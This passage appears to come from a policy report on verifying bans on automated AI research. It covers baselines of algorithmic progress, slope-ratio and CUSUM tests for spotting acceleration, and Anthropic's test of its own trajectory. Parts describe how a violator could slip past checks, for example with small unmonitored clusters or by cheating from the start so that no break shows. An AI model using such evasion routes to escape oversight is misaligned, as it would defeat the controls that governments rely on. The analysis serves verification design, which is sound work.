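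The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, though the two figures may define training differently.

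Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Negotiators could ask the same questions, but they should probably do so before the managers know their answers will set a baseline.

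### Why a headcount says little

Staff is harder to measure than compute, which has a natural unit. The headcounts that Whitfill and Wu used come from a commercial database and include sales and operations staff along with researchers. Their estimates still hold if the share of researchers stayed constant. But a party to an agreement could deliberately change that share by moving engineers from products to research without changing its declared total. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to report researchers and engineers separately and by seniority. This would help, but a person with excellent judgement about experiments would still count the same as an average colleague.

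AI tools also change how much work each person does. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If they are right, 500 researchers with such tools do the work of 700 to 1,000 without them. The figures are self-reported, so they may well be too high. Still, if the baseline counts only people, the extra work would look unexplained even if the agreement allowed the tools.

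In effect, AI systems running in data centres now supply some of the research labour. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither a staff list nor a count of chips would reveal such a shift, so the declaration would also have to state how much compute goes to experiments and how much to running AI systems that do research.

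### How much can small experiments achieve?

Compute limits research less if useful experiments can be small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper, and estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. The original transformer took one machine with eight much older chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total.

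However, computing requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the transformer. The finding that half of the innovations needed little hardware therefore depends heavily on older work.

This growth rate falls between the rates implied by the two views of research. If experiments had to keep pace with frontier models, they should have grown four- to fivefold a year, like training compute. If their size did not matter, there would be no obvious reason for them to grow faster than chips became cheaper, about 1.3-fold a year. But Barnett measured what researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to economise.

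His figures could also be too low, because they leave out failed experiments and most of the follow-up work needed to confirm that an idea holds at scale. They cover only the main training stage of two openly documented model families. Later training stages, where much recent progress has happened, could have quite different requirements.

A small cluster can also make up for its size by running longer. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, assuming they run at 40% of peak speed. That is more than Barnett's estimate for seven of the eight innovations from 2024, though the cluster could reproduce only one or two of the larger ones a year. A violator with several such clusters could use them to look for better methods, then apply the results in its declared training runs. Its declared compute would be accurate, and the improvement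 would appear as a rise in b.

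## Why do estimates of algorithmic progress disagree so widely?

In the worked example, the party's training compute doubled and its best model gained 0.55 units. The extra compute explains 0.116 units, so the other 0.434 must come from better methods and data. At a slope of 0.168, that requires a 13-fold rise in efficiency within a year. The verifying party therefore has to know how unusual a 13-fold rise is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the science for policymakers, gives a normal rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year.

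If the normal rate is 3, the party's new model performs as if it had 4.4 times the declared compute, but if it is 20, the party improved its methods more slowly than average and so has nothing to explain.

### The main estimates

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it falls over time. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and gets a separate rate for each level. The median rate is 16× per year, and the average, using his own weights for the levels, is about 60×.

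Other researchers fit one statistical model to many AI models at once. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and others did this for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell close to threefold each year. Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year on updated data, which means a halving time between 2 and about 20 months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model and estimated about 3 times a year. Ho and colleagues' separate estimate of 6 times a year follows from the slope and the rise in b used in the worked example, since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6.

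*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and accounted for differences between developers. The efficiency shared by all developers rose 7.5-fold between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those periods.

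Two studies by overlapping teams used other methods. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models instead of the cost of training them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing small models trained with older components to small models trained with newer ones.

The table separates pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, from training as a whole.

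| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× |
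| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | none given |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running models, 2024–2025 | 3× | varies with the benchmark |

Anson Ho, the first author of two of these papers, gave his best guess for all training in Epoch AI's newsletter as 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

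Several of the central figures are close to a factor of 3 a year, which Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is mostly a coincidence. He compares the eight-month halving time, a guess of about a factor of 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the factor of 3 a year for running models. He thinks each describes something different.

### Catching up or moving the frontier

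Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reach a known capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help a developer reach a capability that nobody has yet. Researchers cannot observe frontier progress directly, because they would need to know how well an older method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

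Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. Followers can train on the outputs of the leader's models, the leader's methods tend to spread, and everyone knows the goal is attainable. In one dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the top of the scale, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and its growth alone could explain the whole rise in the best score.

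The frontier result comes from comparing two models, and the later one, GPT-4.5, was less efficient than OpenAI's models usually are. Still, if the result is even roughly right, the normal rise in b at the frontier is well below 0.297 units, and the party in the example has more to explain.

The difference between catch-up and frontier rates creates a bias against parties that are behind. With the slope of 0.168, a follower on constant compute gains 0.47 units if its efficiency rises 16-fold in a year, and 0.69 if it rises 60-fold. A verifying party that expected the frontier's gain of 0.297 would find 0.17 to 0.39 units unexplained, more than the gap in the worked example, even though the follower had only copied. Applying the catch-up rate to a leader would be just as harmful, because the leader could then double its rate of progress unnoticed.

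The baseline should therefore depend on how far a party is behind the leaders. A follower has less to copy as it approaches them, so its progress should slow. If it catches up and keeps progressing at the same speed, copying is no longer a good explanation.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods, such as replacing the older LSTM with the transformer, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates by extrapolation that the improvements it tested would together reduce the compute needed by more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Most of that reduction comes from the transformer and from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

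Byrnes shows how this can mislead with a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and is 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Even if nobody had changed the design in those seven years, the usual method would have recorded a tenfold improvement, only because developers trained larger models.

A reader replied that Ho and Besiroglu's data include models of many sizes from the same years, which should let a statistician separate the effect of time from that of scale. That is possible in principle, but the largest models are mostly the newest, so the data separate the two poorly. Ho largely accepts the point about scale, but cautions that the experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs and that scale cannot explain why models kept improving over the past year while training compute grew little.

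The distinction matters a lot for an agreement that limits compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the experimental result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. With the slope of 0.168, those rates add 0.07 and 0.15 units a year. Replacing 0.297 with 0.15 in the worked example doubles the unexplained gain from 0.14 to 0.28. The larger figure is probably too harsh on the party, because the experiments leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

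### What counts as an algorithm

Most estimates count any gain not explained by added compute as algorithmic progress, so they include gains from better data and can include gains from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. An estimate that counted DistilBERT's training compute but not its teacher's would record a gain of more than thirtyfold.

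Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, but Scher includes them because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. The better choice for checking an agreement depends on whether the party has access to a stronger model. Developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so neither choice is easy to apply.

How much the definition matters is clearest in a small case that Byrnes works through. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware supplied a factor of 6, better use of the chips 2.5, better data 8, and better learning algorithms 5. The yearly rate then depends on how many of these one counts:

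| What counts as progress | Fall over seven years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that lowers the cost | 600× | 2.5× |
| Everything except cheaper hardware | 100× | 1.9× |
| Data and learning algorithms | 40× | 1.7× |
| Learning algorithms only | 5× | 1.3× |

The factors are guesses, and Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model. But any other split would show the same spread.

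He also suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed until engineers bring it up to the 60% that the old one reached. Anyone who counts this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms and also counts the new chips in full has counted the same gain twice. A verifying party could make this mistake if it estimated training compute from the number of chips and an assumed speed. A reader of the essay collected published figures for large training runs since 2019, which range from 30 to 55% of peak speed, so the error is likely to be less than twofold, or about 0.1 units.

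Other readers thought Byrnes gives algorithms too little credit. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the small-model experiments had not covered. A member of the team behind those experiments replied that the experiments were meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023. Another reader pointed out that reasoning training made a new kind of data useful, so it makes little sense to ask whether the data or the algorithm caused the gain.

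A verifying party does not have to settle that argument, as long as the baseline and the declaration use the same definition. If the agreement requires parties to declare what they spend on data, the verifying party should leave the gains from data out of the baseline and treat them separately. Otherwise, it should include them in b.

### Training a model and running it

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark on each model by multiplying the amount of text the model processed and produced by the lowest available price. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from competition, so they repeated the calculation using only open-weight models, which any company can host and whose prices should therefore be little more than the cost of the hardware. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was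 about 3-fold a year.

The rate varies widely with the level of performance. Before those corrections, the cost of achieving the highest scores on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold a year.

Gains in running efficiency can't go into the formula for expected gains, which takes training compute as its input. They matter because they let the same chips run more automated researchers, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses them for that purpose. It pools the figure from Gundlach and colleagues with three training estimates and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

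The training estimates also mix the two kinds of computation. An analyst who compares models only by training compute will attribute the gains from longer reasoning to better training. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models appeared to gain about tenfold in training efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of that gain may come from longer reasoning.

### Few models with known training compute

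Every estimate based on past models requires their release dates, capabilities and training compute, but developers now seldom publish training compute. With complete data on so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

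Scher's results have a milder form of this problem. His estimated rate is 30,000 times a year at one capability level and about 2 at another. A critic argued that two notoriously inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had made the early compute requirements look too high. Scher removed both, and his weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought that a method with such scattered results was unreliable and that developers had tuned the later models more heavily for benchmarks. Yet Scher forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in the next year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold. They agreed that a rate of 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

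Statistical models give steadier results, but only because they assume more. Ho and Besiroglu assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The assumption is certainly wrong. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within the same company, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

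With the slope of 0.168, a 41-fold difference corresponds to 0.62 units, more than the frontier gains in a year. The sample includes many small and specialised models, so a company's flagship models probably differ less. Even so, one model above the expected line is weak evidence, so the verifying party needs several models, preferably built for the same purpose.

### The worked example at the extremes

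The preceding section repeated the example with the central estimate from each LLaMA family. The table uses both ends of the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues give for the yearly rise in b in each case.

| Family used to estimate k | Normal yearly rise in b | Unexplained gain with the highest baseline | Unexplained gain with the lowest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.12 to 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
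| LLaMA 2 | 0.05 to 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.24 to 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.23 |

With the LLaMA 2 figures, the same declaration and test scores could mean that the party's model performs as if it had anywhere from three-quarters to six times the declared compute. Its methods would have improved slightly more slowly than normal at the low end and eight times as fast at the high end, which would suggest a very large violation.

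The uncertainty comes from the baseline, so better testing would not reduce it much. A gap of 0.36 units is nearly 9 ECI points, well outside the measurement error for recent frontier models. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if each family's slope were known exactly.

The ends of the intervals are unlikely values, and it would be unfair to accuse a party based on the lowest baseline. A cautious verifying party would use the highest baseline and accuse only when a gain exceeded it. A party that doubled its compute could then gain about 0.6 units in a year without being accused. That is slightly more than the frontier's average gain, so the test would catch only a party that improved faster than the frontier while using less compute than its rivals.

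### AI assistance inside the baseline

A baseline estimated from recent data is also too high for a period when automated research is banned, because AI systems already did some of the research that produced the recent progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each additional ECI point has raised research productivity by about 9%.

Suppose AI assistance had sped up the normal rise in b by 50% (an invented figure). Without it, b would rise by 0.198 units a year instead of 0.297, and the unexplained gain in the example would be 0.24 instead of 0.14. The verifying party would have missed two-fifths of that gain by treating assisted research as normal.

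Older data reflect less AI assistance, but they come from smaller models and a period when the field switched to the transformer, so a baseline built on them could easily be wrong for other reasons. Updating the baseline every year from the parties' own progress would be worse, because if several of them cheated, their violations would raise the baseline.

This bias hides violations, mostly by leading developers, whereas the bias against followers produces false accusations. The two biases shouldn't be expected to cancel out, because they mostly affect different developers.

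### Records and experiments that would help

Developers already hold the most useful records that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders can only estimate. The figures should list post-training compute separately, because public data are too sparse to show how fast post-training efficiency is improving. Governments also have reasons other than verification to want these figures. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself on fixed compute, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs combined.

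Larger experiments would show how much the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI suggests repeating the comparison of old and new components with more compute, and studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

An agreement could also require each party to supply its own baseline. If a party trained three smaller versions of every new flagship model, with a tenth, a thirtieth and a hundredth of its compute, this would add about 14% to the compute used for the main run. The verifying party would then have four models made with the same methods, as many as in each LLaMA family, and could estimate k for that party. It could also ask the party to train a model with last year's methods and this year's compute. The difference between that model and the new one would be the party's actual rise in b. Training this extra model at full size would double the compute needed, while training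 it at a tenth of the size would miss some of the gains that appear only at scale.

These tests would measure how much a party's methods had improved, but the verifying party would still need to know how much those methods would have improved without AI. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals. Detailed ratings from several developers, going back a few years, would at least show which periods AI affected least. A developer could measure AI's effect more directly by having some teams work without AI tools for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams, though few companies would volunteer while competing with each other.

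## How soon would an acceleration show, and how often would the alarm be false?

Because estimates of the baseline differ so widely, a verifying party may prefer to compare a developer with its own past. If the developer's models improved at a steady rate for years and then start to improve twice as fast, the change needs explaining, whatever the values of k and b. The slope ratio measures this change by dividing the rate of capability growth after a chosen date by the rate before it.

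The comparison can mislead if the agreement changes the expected rate. Suppose a frontier developer gained 0.55 units a year before the agreement and then froze its training compute. It should now gain about 0.297 units a year from better methods alone. If it secretly doubles that rate with automated research, it gains 0.594 units a year, for a slope ratio of 1.08, which looks like no change. The verifying party could compare the new slope with the expected one, but it would then need the baseline again. It could instead wait for a new trend to form under the agreement and look for a later break, but a developer that cheated from the first day would show no break.

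### Fitting two lines

To look for a break, an analyst fits two straight lines to capability over time:

C(t) = a + s₁ × t, before the break

C(t) = a + s₁ × τ + s₂ × (t − τ), after the break

Here t is time in years, a is capability at the start, and τ is the date of the break, where the lines meet. Since nobody knows τ in advance, a computer tries many dates, fits the best pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. The analyst usually includes only models that set a new record when they came out, because developers also release small, cheap models that aren't meant to be their best. The test raises an alarm if the slope ratio, s₂ / s₁, exceeds a threshold.

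False alarms happen easily when few models follow the break. Suppose a party's normal rate is 14 ECI points a year, and it releases two models three months apart. The second should score 3.5 points higher. If each score has a random error of about 2 points (one standard deviation), chance alone will make the measured gain at least twice the expected gain about 11% of the time. Searching for τ makes false alarms more likely, because comparing many dates tends to select one where chance has made the slopes differ.

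### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. Model capabilities rose in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then several times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, with random scatter of 0.05 units (about 1.2 ECI points) around the line, and each model takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%, estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, and ran the two-line test on the frontier models with a threshold of 2.

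With moderate noise, the test detected a doubled rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

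Ho and colleagues then generated data with no acceleration. The test still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation but should not be treated as definitive.

These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because the paper gives too little detail about how they were produced. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, while the appendix lists 2.5 and 5. The main text also refers readers to the appendix for a detailed analysis of false alarms, but the appendix has none, so it isn't clear which conditions produced 14% and which 54%. The formula in the appendix adds noise only before the break. This is probably a misprint, but if the program did the same, the reported delays are too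 short.

### One party releases few models

The example settings amount to 60 models a year from the whole industry. The appendix also lists runs with 40 to 120 a year, but gives no separate results for them. Even 40 is far more than one party produces. In the model table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI had 15 new models in the preceding twelve months, of which five beat the company's previous best, and Google had three that beat its own.

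A rough calculation shows how this affects the delay. Suppose a party's old rate was exactly 14 points a year, the verifying party knows when the break would have happened, and each score has an independent random error of 2 points. The verifying party raises an alarm if the new slope is closer to the suspected rate than to the old one. The table shows how long it must wait before false alarms and missed accelerations both fall to 5% or less.

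| Record-setting models per year | Wait if the rate doubles | Wait if the rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 7.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months |

The first row is close to the result of Ho and colleagues. The party's own release schedule is closer to the last two rows, and the real waits would be longer because the verifying party wouldn't know the old slope or the date exactly. After three months, it would have at most one model to judge from.

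The detection times in this table also start when the models begin to improve faster, which is later than the violation. A new method has to go through a training run and then a release before anyone outside can measure it.

Epoch AI's own forecast gives a similar result for the whole frontier. Its September 2026 table includes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, based on 13 earlier ones. If the frontier's rate of improvement had doubled on 9 June 2026, when the fitted data end, a model exactly on the new trend line would not have fallen outside that interval until mid-November, five months later.

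Early in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined three months of results that seemed to show faster progress and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. The evidence for one depended heavily on a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, which may have scored well because of an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later estimated a slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, still with a wide 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

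An agreement could shorten the wait by requiring each party to submit its best current model every month, as in the second row of the table. But monthly versions of the same model would probably share many errors, so the verifying party would learn less from twelve of them than from twelve independent models.

Pooling several parties' models would provide more data, but it would measure the industry frontier rather than each party's own progress. A leader that cheats would probably raise that frontier, but a follower could double its rate of progress without setting an industry record, leaving the frontier unchanged.

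### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran the test on real models. It placed a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just under their threshold of 2, so the test raised no alarm. But most other evidence suggests that the acceleration was real. For example, METR's time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four months at some point in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

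Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the exercise with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.85. To see how much this depended on particular models, the researchers resampled the data and refitted the lines. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. If two governments had signed an agreement at the end of 2023, these data could not have shown whether the acceleration began before or after it.

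The resampling also shows how weak the signal was. Two lines always fit better than one, so the researchers used two standard scores that penalise the extra line. Two lines scored better than one in 90% of the samples on one measure and in about 80% on the other. In the remaining samples, a single line scored better even though the rate had nearly doubled across the whole industry and the data covered more than a year and a half after the break.

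A forecaster in September 2024 would have had little reason for alarm. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from early that month, five months after the estimated break, and found that it would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before the change, so the study could easily have missed an acceleration there.

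On the three measures that accelerated, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's September update puts the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

| Analysis | Slower rate per year | Faster rate per year | Slope ratio |
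|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, split by date | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, split by date | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI's September update, split by type of model | 6 points | 14 points | about 2.2 |

With a threshold of 2, only the last of these would raise an alarm, though all three describe much the same change. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on the method as well as the threshold.

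The two-line test also assumes that progress is steady except at the break. In the April study, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the separate lines. If one of those curves is right, progress across the industry is always speeding up slightly, and the test will eventually report a break for nearly every developer, including those that changed nothing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues instead that progress comes in S-shaped waves, with reasoning as the second, and predicts a plateau soon unless another breakthrough follows. Epoch AI's data up to June 2026 show a straight line with no plateau. But if progress comes in waves, each new wave would look like a violation while it was rising.

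Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, and it checked its results on daily values interpolated between releases. The verifying party should run the same check, because a developer may start releasing every small improvement without changing how it does research.

### How many alarms would be true?

If violations are rare, most of a test's alarms will be false even if it catches most violations. Suppose 1,000 parties are each tested once, and 5% of them are cheating. Suppose also the test catches 90% of the cheats (an assumed figure) and raises a false alarm for 38% of the compliant parties.

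- Of the 50 parties that cheat, 45 trigger an alarm.
- Of the 950 that comply, 361 trigger an alarm.
- The alarms total 406, and 45 of them, or 11%, are correct.

An alarm therefore raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 11%, and eight out of nine alarms concern innocent parties. The result depends mostly on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Chance of a violation after an alarm |
|---|---|
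| 54% | 8% |
| 38% | 11% |
| 14% | 25% |
| 4.7% | 50% |

The absence of an alarm is a little more informative. Only 5 of the 594 parties that trigger no alarm are cheating, so the chance that a party is cheating falls from 5% to just under 1% if it triggers no alarm.

This calculation overstates the test's accuracy because it treats every real acceleration as a violation. The 38% comes from simulations in which nothing accelerated, so it counts only alarms caused by noise. Real developers also speed up for lawful reasons. Suppose a fifth of the compliant parties do so during the period and the test flags 90% of them too. The false alarm rate then rises to 48%, and an alarm means a 9% chance of a violation.

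Some violations would also leave the pace of progress unchanged, for instance if a chip shortage limited what the extra researchers could do. If half of violations had no effect on the trajectory, the test would flag that half only at its false-alarm rate. It would then catch 64% of all violations, and the chance of a violation after an alarm would be 6.5%, hardly more than before the test.

### Testing after every release

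A verifying party would probably rerun the test whenever a party released a new model, and each run could produce a false alarm. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, five releases a year would produce at least one false alarm in 23% of years. With a 38% rate per test, that would rise to 91% of years. The true figures would be lower because successive tests reuse most of the same data, but they would still grow with every test.

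Ho and colleagues call their own method fairly ad hoc and suggest that techniques from sequential testing might do better. Sequential methods are designed for data that arrive one result at a time. One of the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers have long used to notice when a manufacturing process drifts. Applied to a party's models, it would keep a running total:

new total = old total + measured gain − expected gain − allowance

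If the total falls below zero, the verifying party resets it to zero. If the total rises above a fixed limit, the party raises an alarm. The allowance stops small excesses from adding up, and is commonly set to half the excess the party wants to detect.

If a party is expected to gain 14 points a year and releases five record-setting models a year, its expected gain is 2.8 points per model. Doubling the rate would add another 2.8 points per model, and the allowance is half of that, or 1.4. Each model therefore adds its measured gain minus 4.2 to a running total, which cannot fall below 0. If the limit is 5.7 and the next five gains are 4.5, 1.5, 6.5, 7.0 and 5.6 points, the total goes to 0.3, 0, 2.3, 5.1 and 6.5. The fifth model triggers the alarm because the last three gains are extraordinary together, though none is on its own.

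A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes that each measured gain has an independent error of 2.8 points, the error in the difference between two scores that each have an error of 2 points.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 points | 2 years | 6 months |
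| 5.7 points | 8 years | 11 months |
| 8.5 points | 24 years | 15 months |
| 11.3 points | 68 years | 20 months |

In practice, the test should do somewhat better than the table suggests, because the errors of successive gains partly cancel out: a model that scores too high makes the next gain look too small. An error in the expected gain would make the test worse. A baseline 7 points a year too low would use up the whole allowance, and random errors alone would then push an innocent party over the 5.7-point limit after about two years on average.

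The delay matters because a party that has doubled its rate gains an extra month of normal progress for every month before the alarm. With the 5.7-point limit, it would be almost a year ahead by the time the alarm came. Even so, with ten compliant parties under observation, that limit would produce more than one false alarm a year.

Some safety policies avoid most false alarms by looking only for very large changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on AI companies' safety policies, discusses a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If the normal rate is 14 points a year, a party would have to gain 17.5 points in three months instead of 3.5, so an error of a few points would hardly matter. But a violator could greatly increase its research labour without reaching that threshold. In the earlier calculation with fixed compute,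 ten times the labour raised research effort only 4.6-fold, even with the estimate most favourable to automation.

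## What did Anthropic find when it tested its own trajectory?

In April 2026 Anthropic ran the two-line test on its own models. It had full records of how it built them and could question everyone involved, which is more than a verifying party could expect, so this is the closest thing to a real trial of the inference. The result appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

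Anthropic ran the test because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. One threshold in the policy is AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips. Anthropic reasons that if its models' general capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI is probably not accelerating its progress. If they are improving faster, it has to investigate why.

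A ban on automated research would set a much lower limit. A developer could hand a large part of its research to AI systems, progress 20% faster and stay far below Anthropic's threshold.

### The measurement

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models are in Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones. Like Epoch, Anthropic used each model's best score across settings. It fitted the trend only to its record-setting models.

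Anthropic estimated the error in each score by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covers 95% of the results. The range for Mythos Preview was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. This method measures how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks go into the index, but it can't show whether the whole collection happens to favour Anthropic's newest models. The company calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty.

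Anthropic put the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3:

| Last model before the jump | Slope before the break | Slope after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the only later model is Mythos Preview, which came out two months afterward. Over two months, an error of one point in its score changes the slope by six points a year. If Mythos Preview scored three points too high, correcting the score would lower the ratio from 4.3 to about 3.1.

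Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. In a further check, it refitted the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break when it was new, the jump at Mythos Preview would mean little. A verifying party should copy this check, but Anthropic gives no figures from it. The card is also not quite consistent about how stable the result is. Anthropic refers to the "relative stability" of the ratio in the section on the trajectory, but writes in the conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

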